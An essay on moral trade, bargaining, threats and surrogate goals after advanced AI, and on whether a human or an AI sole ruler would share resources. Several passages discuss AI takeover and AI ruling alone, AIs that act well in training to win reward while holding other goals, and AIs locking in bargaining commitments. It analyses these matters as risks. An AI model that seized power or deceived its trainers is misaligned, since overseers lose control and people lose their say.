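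People could also delegate the decision to a panel of experts, an assembly chosen by lot or a group of AI advisers. What happens to the ten then depends on what the body is trying to do. If it tries to give everyone as much of what they want as possible, it will probably let the ten have their galaxies, since the others would lose so little. If it tries to combine everyone's judgements about what is best, it may treat the ten as people who have made a mistake. One method for combining judgements, the Kemeny–Young rule, picks the ranking of options that conflicts least with the voters' own rankings, comparing two options at a time. Ninety similar rankings would easily outweigh ten odd ones. Deliberation would at least give the ten a chance to change minds, which would help them more if their view is correct and they can show it.

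Most democracies elect their leaders by plurality vote, in which each voter names one candidate. Forethought considers this one of the worst available methods. Researchers have recommended better ones for decades, but hardly any major institution has adopted them. One example is approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. A new voting rule changes who has power, so the people who would have to approve it often have reasons not to. The rules people choose for the first institutions after advanced AI could therefore last a long time, even if everyone knows of better ones.

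### First claims on space

People can only trade galaxies that they already own. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that ownership will in practice follow a rule of "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to take space resources keeps them indefinitely. He expects large-scale settlement to start perhaps only a few years after people realise it is close. In the online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries, and that we shouldn't expect binding international treaties on space to hold.

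An early lead could matter even if nobody uses it. A Forethought podcast episode from November 2026 discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and why this could influence a grand bargain between the US and China even without a space race. In Nash's terms, the rockets would improve what one side gets if the talks fail. The forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes the stronger claim that whoever owned a Dyson swarm (a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun) would control the future, because no economy on Earth could compete with it.

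Equal shares might not stay equal for long if people can sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a forum post, criticises a scenario in which people receive claims to space and can sell them for assets on Earth, so that today's rich end up owning much of the cosmos. The post compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes that nobody be allowed to sell or mortgage their share. It also suggests giving out only the nearest 1,000 light-years at first and more distant shells of space in later rounds, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds.

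A ban on sales would protect Dana from selling too early, but it would also stop the expanders from buying galaxies that the homesteaders hardly need. Staged allocation seems the better compromise, because it lets people trade what they have while leaving most of space unallocated until they know more about what they want. But as one commenter on the post noticed, if each round gives equal shares to everyone alive, people can get more by making copies of themselves beforehand.

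### The case for markets and elections

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are much less worried about first claims. They think the institutions best suited to the far future are the ones rich democracies already have, which are markets and elected governments that correct market failures. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who was right that early industry concentrated capital and pushed down wages but did not foresee how property rights, contracts and the welfare state would change the outcome.

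Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had large early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a firm that grows too powerful. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property rights in space, even on a first-come basis, to common ownership or tiny equal shares. Common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources, and with tiny shares, anyone who wants to use a large area needs many owners to agree. In *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought podcast episode about their paper, they suggested that auctions might work better than equal allocation. They also doubted that anyone could monopolise the sun's energy, since newcomers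 could add their own collectors.

This is a good reply to the fear that galaxies will lie idle, but it is less useful for working out who ends up with the value. The first owner is paid when he sells, and the buyer is whoever will pay most, which depends on wealth as well as on how much people care. An owner with linear values might not sell at all. If he wants as much matter and energy as possible, there may be no substitute for them.

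Goldstein and Salib answer that even owners like this can gain by specialising. One civilisation could study propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers, and both would get more from their galaxies by sharing the results. They would also reach more of the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach every year. These gains could be large, but they don't change anyone's share. If shared technology makes every galaxy twice as productive, a group with 1 per cent of the galaxies produces twice as much as before, but still only 1 per cent of what it could produce by using that technology in every galaxy.

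The argument for democracy relies partly on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader of a million people has $10 million to give to his supporters or spend on a public project worth $50 to every resident. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can give each of them $100,000, so he pays them instead of funding the project. If he needs 500,000, he can give each of them only $20, so the project is the better way to keep their support.

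This gives leaders a reason to provide public goods even if they don't care about them, which complements the argument that voters would tax themselves to pay for consensus goods. It helps the ten people with the strange minds less, since a leader who needs half the votes has little reason to fund a good that only a tenth of the voters want. The theory also assumes that leaders need people's support. Forethought's podcast notes raise the possibility that loyal AI officials and soldiers could let an autocrat rule without a human coalition.

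Elections can also make a bargain last when the disagreement point changes. Goldstein and Salib borrow a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich offer to share their wealth while revolution is likely. The poor have little reason to believe them, because the rich could stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because the vote is hard to take back and lets them set taxes. If advanced AI made revolution impossible, elites would lose this reason for sharing power. Goldstein and Salib think the pressure to share power could also grow, because new technology might put powerful weapons in ordinary people's hands, and AI agents might become a group that leaders have to satisfy.

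Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to matter more as enhanced humans and many kinds of AI widen the range of values. Voting gives different groups influence, legislatures let them write explicit compromises, and rights keep the majority from overriding everyone else. But cheap copying threatens this system, because if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. The remedies they consider include denying the vote to AIs that only follow a human's orders, capping AIs' total share of the vote, and limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They would probably put such rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

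### Lock-in and viatopia

Elections let people remove bad leaders and reverse bad policies, and Goldstein and Salib think this ability will matter more in a less predictable future. It matters little if the important decisions become permanent before voters can reverse them. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that people today can substantially affect the long-term future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in.

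Goldstein and Salib reply that the best-known argument for lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to stop one from emerging. They don't see why the many groups in a democracy would agree to create one.

That seems right about one institution imposing its values on everyone, but shares can become permanent without one. Once settlers have reached a distant galaxy, voters on Earth can't easily take it back. Goldstein and Salib value elections because every policy remains provisional, yet the property rights they recommend for space could be among the hardest decisions to reverse.

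MacAskill proposes aiming for a good position from which to choose. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls this position "viatopia", a halfway stage that puts a society on course for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in the same way. It would aim for wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It would also keep many futures possible and try to ensure that better arguments win over time. He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have always done badly, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

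Goldstein and Salib call this "faint-hearted" liberalism, because it sounds liberal in general but could become illiberal in practice. They focus on a more formal definition of viatopia in one of MacAskill's notes, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy. It has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. The coup is worth only 10 per cent on average, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a supporter of viatopia should choose.

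The example is a problem for anyone who would maximise the chance of passing the threshold. MacAskill's definition doesn't require that, and someone could use viatopia to describe a good position and still choose the option with the highest expected value. The criticism is stronger against the "long reflection", an earlier idea of MacAskill and Toby Ord's, in which a safe society would spend a long time working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. Growth of 3 per cent a year would make the economy more than 350 times larger within two centuries. Goldstein and Salib ask whether a society could delay such change without blocking growth, and perhaps banning space settlement. Staged allocation is a milder way to gain time, since it would delay only some of the claims.

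### Whose preferences does a market satisfy?

Much of the case for markets relies on a result in economics that trade, under ideal conditions, leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world where one ruler owns everything and gets exactly what he wants is also Pareto-efficient. A second result is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including one where everybody does well, given the right transfers of wealth beforehand. So how good the outcome is depends heavily on those transfers, which Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic governments to make.

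They also concede that "welfare" in these results means the satisfaction of preferences. They accept that value lock-in might be more worrying if a good life consists instead of pleasure, friendship or art, because a market could then give people everything they wanted and still miss much of what matters. They nonetheless reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who care about what is good, because markets can serve people well even when everyone in them is selfish. An evaluator who shares their view of welfare has good reason to find this reassuring. A hedonist has less reason to, because an efficient market would let the highest bidders for the galaxies fill them with shrines to themselves if they wanted to.

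## Could threats cost more than trade gains?

Bargains work best when people can commit to doing what others want. But people who can do that can also commit to doing what others dread unless their demands are met. Once people start making such threats, the gains from trade look much less secure.

Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value at all. This is a value-destroying threat, a commitment to do something another party finds bad unless that party gives in. Suppose Bob owns 100 galaxies, and Alice threatens to use one of hers for cruelty that he considers as bad as ten galaxies of his ideal are good. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he is left with the equivalent of 90 galaxies. If he gives her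 nine galaxies, he is left with 91. Giving in is slightly better for him, but either way he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. By contrast, he could turn down a trade like Victoria and Paul's without ending up worse off.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something she could easily make for him. Forethought worries less about these threats because she can usually put more pressure on him with the same resources by threatening a specific harm.

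### Why bargaining creates targets

A sole ruler has nobody left to extort. He may treat animals badly if he doesn't care about them, but he has no reason to look for the treatment that would upset Bob most, since Bob has nothing to give him. In a plural future, Bob owns something worth taking, and anyone who knows his values knows how to pressure him. A sole ruler's world still isn't safe, because he could be cruel for enjoyment.

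Threats are often hard to believe because carrying one out leaves the threatener worse off. Advanced technology could make them more credible. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill points out that groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they really would produce what others find bad unless their demands were met.

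If everyone could predict everyone else, people would either give in to threats or never receive them, so nobody would have to carry one out. The AI conflict researcher Anthony DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt this. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but that each need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's, and then no deal is possible. His *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) adds that an agent might deliberately stop receiving news of the other side's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it. If both agents do this, they are even more likely to make incompatible demands, and each then does whatever it said it would do if talks failed.

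### How small a share is enough?

Suppose trade gives an evaluator a score of G, carrying out threats against her values uses a share t of all resources, and a unit of resources spent on bads counts w times as much as a unit spent on goods. Her total is G − t × w, so by her values the future is worse than an empty one when t × w is greater than G. With G = 0.4 and w = 10, spending 4 per cent of resources on threats reduces her total to zero. The figures below only illustrate the arithmetic.

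| Score from trade (G) | Break-even share if w = 1 | If w = 10 | If w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The lower row could describe one of a hundred equal groups with linear values and no good hybrid. People who gain least from trade have the least to offset any losses from threats.

An even smaller share of resources spent on threats would cancel what trade added. If the evaluator would have scored 0.1 with neither trade nor threats, trade added only 0.3, and with w = 10 she loses that gain once threats use 3 per cent of resources. The risk matters even if threats are unlikely, because a one in ten chance that they use 40 per cent of resources does as much expected damage as the certainty that they use 4 per cent.

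The result depends heavily on w. In Forethought's example, 1 per cent of resources goes to the worst possible threats. If goods and bads weigh the same, this lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points, one for the lost goods and one for the added bads. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Someone might use a high w because she thinks suffering matters more than happiness, or because she thinks they matter equally but intense suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than enough happiness to make up for it.

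### Which moral views remain hopeful?

Forethought works through several types of moral view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of future resources.

| Is there a ceiling on value? | How does the view count goods and bads? | Do bads weigh much more? | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together | No | Likely |
| Yes | Together | Yes | Unlikely |
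| Yes | Separately | Either | Unlikely |
| No | Either | No | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids |
| No | Either | Yes | Unlikely |

How an evaluator counts goods and bads can change the result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 galaxies contain what she values, ten contain executed threats, and her view reaches its ceiling at 100 galaxies' worth of good. If she weighs goods and bads equally and subtracts the bads before applying the ceiling, she has 290 galaxies' worth left and still gets the full score of 1. If each bad galaxy instead counts 50 times as much as a good one, her total is 300 − 500 = −200, which is worse than nothing.

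Now suppose she scores goods and bads separately. Goods can add at most 1, however many galaxies they fill. If ten bad galaxies are enough to take her score for bads down to a floor of −1, her total can't rise above 0, even if goods fill all the remaining galaxies. If there is no floor, every further threat lowers her total.

Without threats, trade would disappoint only people with linear values. If threats occur, the outlook is clearly hopeful only under a view that puts a ceiling on value, subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, and doesn't give bads much extra weight. Forethought, which doubts views of this kind, concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. The table supports this conclusion better than it supports any forecast. Forethought doesn't estimate how many resources executed threats would use.

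### Paying up

Bob can lose 90 per cent of what he has even if Alice never harms an animal. This happens if ten people like her threaten him in turn and he gives each of them nine of his 100 galaxies. Each concession makes sense on its own, but it also shows the next extortionist that he gives in to threats.

Forethought suggests that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they would lose resources to extortion and never gain any from it. Someone like Bob is also exposed because he cares about every animal in the universe and can't guard them all, while a homesteader who cares only about her own galaxy can guard it. But if Bob thought it wrong ever to give in to extortion, and everyone knew it, threatening him would be pointless.

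### Outlawing threats or refusing to give in

The law already forbids many threats. Threatening violence is often a crime, and courts may not enforce a contract that someone signed under duress. But the law doesn't cover every value-destroying threat, which Forethought takes as a sign that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively. If Alice may lawfully keep animals in terrible conditions, she can offer to stop for a fee, much like the neighbour who offers not to build a second storey. Forethought also doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last. Groups that expect to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

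Bob could instead commit in advance never to give in. If Alice learns of this before she commits herself, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But if she has already committed, or doesn't believe him, the animals suffer. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann describes a further risk. A commitment like Bob's makes threateners worse off, so they may discourage others from making one by punishing those who do, targeting what those people really care about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive, and thinks such commitments might still be worthwhile.

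### Surrogate goals

Baumann himself proposes giving threateners something harmless to threaten. He imagines an agent who is afraid of death threats and therefore adopts a surrogate goal: she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Extortionists would then threaten to make the sphere. She might still pay them, but if she refused and they went ahead, the only result would be a platinum sphere. Humans can't easily change their values like this, but Bob could build an AI that negotiates for him and gives preventing the sphere as much weight as preventing cruelty to animals.

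This protects the animals but not Bob's galaxies, since his AI would give in as often as before. That is partly intentional, because Alice has no reason to punish Bob for a change that doesn't reduce how much she can extort.

She also has no reason to prefer the sphere if both threats work equally well. Bob can make his AI slightly more willing to give in to threats about the sphere, but he may not know how much more is enough. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that Alice may know things Bob doesn't about what each threat would require of her. To be confident that she will choose the sphere, he has to make threatening it clearly more profitable, so he loses more to extortion.

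Alice also has to believe that the AI cares about preventing spheres. People usually infer values from behaviour, but an AI would waste resources if it worked to prevent spheres when nobody was threatening to make one. If it ignores spheres, she may doubt that it minds them. Baumann hopes developers could build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, which would remove this problem.

The scheme is harder to carry out with many people. Suppose a million people care about animals and each chooses a different surrogate. Alice can pressure only one of them by threatening a sphere, but she can pressure all of them by threatening animals, so she may go back to threatening animals. The group would do better to agree on one surrogate, but each member might prefer a less common one that attracts fewer threats.

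### A first experiment

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

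A prompt that explained the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) came closest to making the models respond to surrogate threats as they did to ordinary ones. A method with three prompts came a close second. The first prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals. The researchers prefer this method overall because it had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

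The results show that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, at least in simple cases. The experiment used old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could only give in or refuse. In real disputes, a target might answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money is. The experiment also had no threatener who could choose between targets, so it didn't test whether threats would move to the harmless one.

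Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, some models never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat is to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the user suspends a campaign. A surrogate goal copies a model's existing response to threats, so it is only as sensible as that response.

### Would everyone adopt such a scheme?

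Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Another is simulated conflict, where the parties agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting.

Parties may still refuse to join, because they might worry that the others will demand more if failure does less harm. They might also insist on different schemes and end up in a new dispute. But *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and two colleagues, argues that if agents are transparent enough to one another, each plausibly has its own reason to use strategies that guarantee everyone at least their least preferred trade. This result assumes that each agent can verify how the other would have responded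 to different commitments, and that they commit independently of each other.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use schemes such as surrogate goals by default, but that people could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no one would be left to approve it.

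There is very little public research on any of this. Forethought says that people who study threats are reluctant to share their work widely because learning about threats can make them more likely. It also says that it hasn't looked into the subject much itself. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. Much of the published work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group that was trying to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. Secrecy may be wise, but it keeps outsiders from knowing whether the problem is nearly solved or hardly anyone is working on it.

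### People who mainly want to prevent suffering

Joint funding of consensus goods could make threats more effective. Forethought's essay on moral public goods notes that if a group can pool its resources for something all its members like, others may find it easier to threaten the group with something all its members dislike. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave most members worse off by their own values, because they also gain so much from pooling.

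Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering gains much less than most people do from new civilisations of happy people, but still bears the risk that a threatener will create suffering. Forethought accepts that joint funding might be bad for such a person. She could reasonably oppose it even though nearly everyone else would be right to support it.

But compromise can also help her. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method, and the two sides agree that the company may use it only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less than they would without a deal. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he would let others do it and hopes that they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return. He admits that such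 bargains depend on power, so a small group may get only weak safeguards.

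## Could a sole ruler, human or AI, produce the same gains?

A group with little power may get only weak safeguards from a bargain, but it gets something, because the others want its agreement. A sole ruler doesn't need anyone's agreement. Such a ruler already owns nearly everything, so other people have hardly anything to offer, and nobody powerful defends the values the ruler doesn't hold.

How likely a value is to have at least one powerful defender depends on how many people hold power. Suppose a fraction p of all people hold the value and chance decides which n people have power. Each of them lacks the value with probability 1 − p, so they all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them holds it is therefore

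1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one person in 1,000 holds a value and power-holders are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is 0.1 per cent with a sole ruler, about 1 per cent with ten power-holders, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99.9 per cent with 10,000.

The formula assumes that power-holders are independent draws from the population, which real ones rarely are. If 10,000 power-holders belonged to 100 blocs whose members all thought alike, the effective n would be 100, and the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A value can also be present among power-holders without having any influence. Someone with linear values and a ten-thousandth of all resources starts with a score of only 0.0001, and the other power-holders may outvote her on how to use even those resources.

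A sole ruler might produce some of the gains that a plural future would. They might have resources left over after satisfying their own wants, or they might care about what other people want. They might also have promised shares to supporters while gaining power, or give some power away once they had it. The likelihood of each depends on what kind of human or AI would seize power.

### Who seizes power?

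In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. People who would take over the world are more likely than the average person to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness), and some might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over would also be worse than the average AI, and Davidson thinks this difference could matter more for AIs because we know much less about what they will value.

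Suppose, for illustration, that value scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. Suppose also that only agents scoring below −1 seize power. The average AI is then better than the average human, but the AIs that seize power score about −2.8 on average, compared with −1.5 for the humans who do.

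Davidson then says that a cut-off like this isn't quite right, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects the law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. He leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

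This is some comfort to an evaluator who hopes the AI will happen to want what she wants, but much less to one who hopes to bargain with it. Respect for other people's property and freedom is what would make a ruler keep his promises or share power, and humans and AIs that take over are less likely to have it.

Several commenters on Davidson's post dispute that the AI's goals would be good. One points out that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (that is, by rewarding success) often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and expects those goals to be alien. Davidson thinks that AIs and humans will pick out the same broad concepts, so even an AI with the wrong goals would care about things we understand. Another commenter notes that these claims are compatible. In one well-known kind of failure, a network meant to identify tumours learns to identify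 measuring rulers instead, which is the wrong goal but one we can understand. But understanding an AI's wrong goal would not make the outcome any better for the people living under it.

Another objection is that a capable enough AI would behave well during training to get the reward, whatever its goals were, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of those goals. One reader accepted most of Davidson's reasoning but not his conclusion, writing that the arguments made him think human takeover would be better in expectation, with significant uncertainty.

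### Would anything be left over?

One commenter is hopeful about human rulers because few people, and especially few power-seekers, have strong preferences about other galaxies. He imagines a future that is bad wherever the dictator looks, somewhat better wherever the dictator can send messages without long delays, and pretty good everywhere else. Since nearly all the reachable universe is very far away, an evaluator with linear values would find this future close to ideal.

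But the ruler would have to let other people use those galaxies. Another commenter asks why he would, when he could send out self-replicating probes to store all the matter and energy in reach and keep himself alive for as long as physics allows. Even a ruler who wanted nothing more for himself might worry that settlers in a distant galaxy would one day return to overthrow him. He might also never stop wanting more. If each doubling of his wealth adds the same amount to his welfare, each extra galaxy adds less than the last but always adds something, as with the ruler in the funding model who buys simulations of himself without limit.

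An AI's wants depend on its training. Davidson expects much of that training to consist of automatically scored tasks, which might instil drives such as making good use of resources and doing only what the task requires. An AI with those drives seems unlikely to leave galaxies unused for others. Developers could try to make AIs easier to satisfy. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests making them risk-averse, so that they prefer a guarantee of some of what they want to a small chance of a lot. He thinks a misaligned AI like that would be more likely to strike a deal than to attempt a takeover. If he is right, the AIs that are easiest to satisfy will mostly not end up ruling alone, so a sole human ruler is more likely than a sole AI ruler to leave a surplus.

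### Does the ruler care what other people want?

A commenter argues that once people's physical needs are met, most of their desires are about how others feel and behave towards them. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower in fear, they need other people to exist. He doubts that imitations from an AI would satisfy them.

His opponent in the discussion predicts that AIs will be at least as satisfying as human companions, since developers could make them funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human. An uncaring dictator could then replace everyone with AIs. Past conquerors protected at least some people, such as an inner circle, partly because they needed help, as every ruler so far has. The prediction about companions may be right for some people, but a ruler who wants to be admired by the people he grew up among can't get that from a machine.

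Even so, a ruler can want people around without wanting them to get what they want. A dictator who needs a cheering crowd could keep a few million people on one planet and use the remaining galaxies for himself. The evaluator gains more from a ruler who wants other people's wishes to come true, and an AI might be more likely than a narcissist to want this. Developers train AIs to be helpful, and Davidson thinks they might partly succeed in giving an AI the values they intended but fail to make it averse to seizing power. Such an AI might use a good deal of its resources to give people what they asked for.

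If the training failed more completely, the AI might have no use for people. According to one reply to Davidson, an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent human wants extinction, while many goals an AI might have would cause it as a side effect. Extinction would end any hope of sharing, whereas people living under a cruel human regime might later get a larger share.

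A ruler with superintelligent advisers could ask what all his subjects would have agreed to if they had bargained as equals, and he would probably get a good answer. But knowing what others want wouldn't make him care about it. Forethought suspects that most people wouldn't follow even their own more reflective selves' advice if they disliked it, and they have even less reason to act on a bargain between strangers.

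### Promises made on the way up

A human who wants to take over has usually needed helpers, who can ask for something in return. If he needs 1,000 of them and promises each a share of space, then by the formula a value held by one person in 1,000 has up to a 63 per cent chance of being represented. The real chance would probably be much lower, because people who help with a coup are unlikely to be a random sample.

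Advanced AI weakens the position of a would-be ruler's supporters in two ways. It can do the work of soldiers and officials, so he needs fewer people, and once he has won, those he did need may have no way to make him give them their agreed shares. They would have to secure those shares beforehand, for example by insisting that the AI soldiers obey the agreement and not the ruler. Supporters who understood this could demand it while he still depended on them, but he would have a strong reason to delay until he no longer needed them.

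An AI might also need human help, at least early on, to get computers, money or legal permission. It could offer people a share of the future in return, and if it was risk-averse, it might prefer that to a fight. It might also make its promise binding by building successors that care about keeping it. But the more capable the AI is when it tries to take power, the less it needs anyone's help. One commenter on Davidson's post thinks this is the main difference between the two cases, since no human can dominate humanity without many willing supporters and a powerful enough AI could. That is true of a human without AI, but one whose AIs do whatever he asks is in much the same position as the AI, so the advantage of a human ruler lasts only while he still relies on people.

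### Giving power back

A secure ruler has less to fear from sharing. Davidson observes that people with dark triad traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and that someone who already leads the world amid great abundance has less to gain by mistreating others. This is a good reason to expect the ruler to be less cruel than his rise to power would suggest, but a weaker reason to expect him to give away galaxies, which he might want for their own sake.

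Human rulers have also always died, and their heirs have sometimes wanted better things for everyone, but a dictator with advanced AI might become immortal.

A commenter on Davidson's post asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 3.6 how it would act as part of a world government. It replied that it would see itself as a temporary guardian and work towards handing power back safely. This answer to a hypothetical question is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a far more capable system that had just seized power against its developers' wishes, since that system would already have ignored one instruction to leave people in charge.

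An AI ruler could also share resources without sharing power. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses AI as a benevolent dictator and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. If people could keep and trade what they received, they could make moral trades and fund consensus goods much as they would in a plural future. But the outcome would still depend on the AI's values if it could take the resources back whenever it disliked people's plans. The same is true of a human dictator's gifts, and there seems to be little evidence about which ruler would be more likely to make them permanent.

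### Partners the ruler will never meet

A ruler without partners on Earth might have some elsewhere. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced the idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which depends on a claim about rational choice and a claim about the size of the universe.

Imagine you and another person are in separate rooms, and each of you can take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Whatever the other person does, you end up a dollar richer by taking the dollar than by sending the $3. But if the other person is an exact copy of you, who will reason just as you do, they will make the same choice. You will each have $1 if you take the dollar and $3 if you send the $3. Your choice is excellent evidence of your copy's choice, even though it doesn't cause it. A near-copy who differs only in the colour of their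 shoes would almost certainly choose as you do, and the evidence gets weaker as the other person becomes less like you.

The universe may extend far beyond what we could ever reach, and may even be infinite. If so, it probably contains many agents who face decisions like ours and reason somewhat as we do. Supporters of ECL think that our helping agents with other values is evidence that agents elsewhere will promote our values.

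*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction co-written by Chi Nguyen, gives an example in which a million agents each choose between $1 for their own values and $3 split evenly among everyone's values. Ten thousand of them, including you, share your values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same one by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if not. If you take the dollar, you can expect about 20 more agents with your values to do so because of this link, so about $21 goes to your values. If you share, only three cents of your $3 goes to your values, but you can expect about 1,010 more agents to share, each also sending three cents to your values, for a total of about $30.

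Halving all these probabilities would roughly halve both totals, so sharing would still be better. The result depends on how strongly your choice is linked to the choices of agents with different values, relative to its link to the choices of agents who share yours. In this example, sharing is better only if the first link is at least about a third as strong as the second.

### Why a dictator might pay for consensus goods

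Consensus goods suit ECL especially well because everyone who values them benefits from all the spending, so nobody has to divide it between value systems. Forethought measures the gain by a ratio:

(correlated agents who share the ruler's consensus values) ÷ (correlated agents who share his private values).

Strictly, each agent should count in proportion to how closely its decision correlates with his.

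Forethought's dictator values a dollar of simulations of himself five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, so on his own he buys no consensium. Suppose that a trillion equally rich rulers elsewhere also value consensium, and that nobody else values his simulations. Suppose too that the other rulers' decisions have a 1 per cent correlation with his. If he moves a dollar to consensium, he can then expect them to move about $10 billion in total. This is twice what he needs for the switch to be worthwhile, so he spends almost everything on consensium, just as ten billion people would if they coordinated. Forethought thinks the multiplier, which is ten billion here, could be much larger, perhaps more than 10^30.

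He also can't free-ride. If he keeps his money and hopes the others will pay, his decision is evidence that they are keeping theirs. ECL therefore needs no taxes or contracts, and it works almost as well when one person holds all the power on Earth as when billions share it.

All this assumes that the ruler should care what his choice is evidence of. Under causal decision theory, which has many academic defenders, he should consider only what his choice causes. Since he can't cause anything in places beyond his reach, he should buy the simulations. Under evidential decision theory, he should choose the act that would be the best news, which favours consensium. A ruler who wasn't sure which theory was right might still choose consensium, because much more is at stake if the evidential theory is correct. But a ruler could also find this reasoning too strange to act on.

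The correlations are just as disputed. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' decisions may correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. In the extreme case, the dictator's choice would be evidence only about the choices of exact copies of himself. The ratio would then be about 1, and he would go back to buying simulations. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are correlated.

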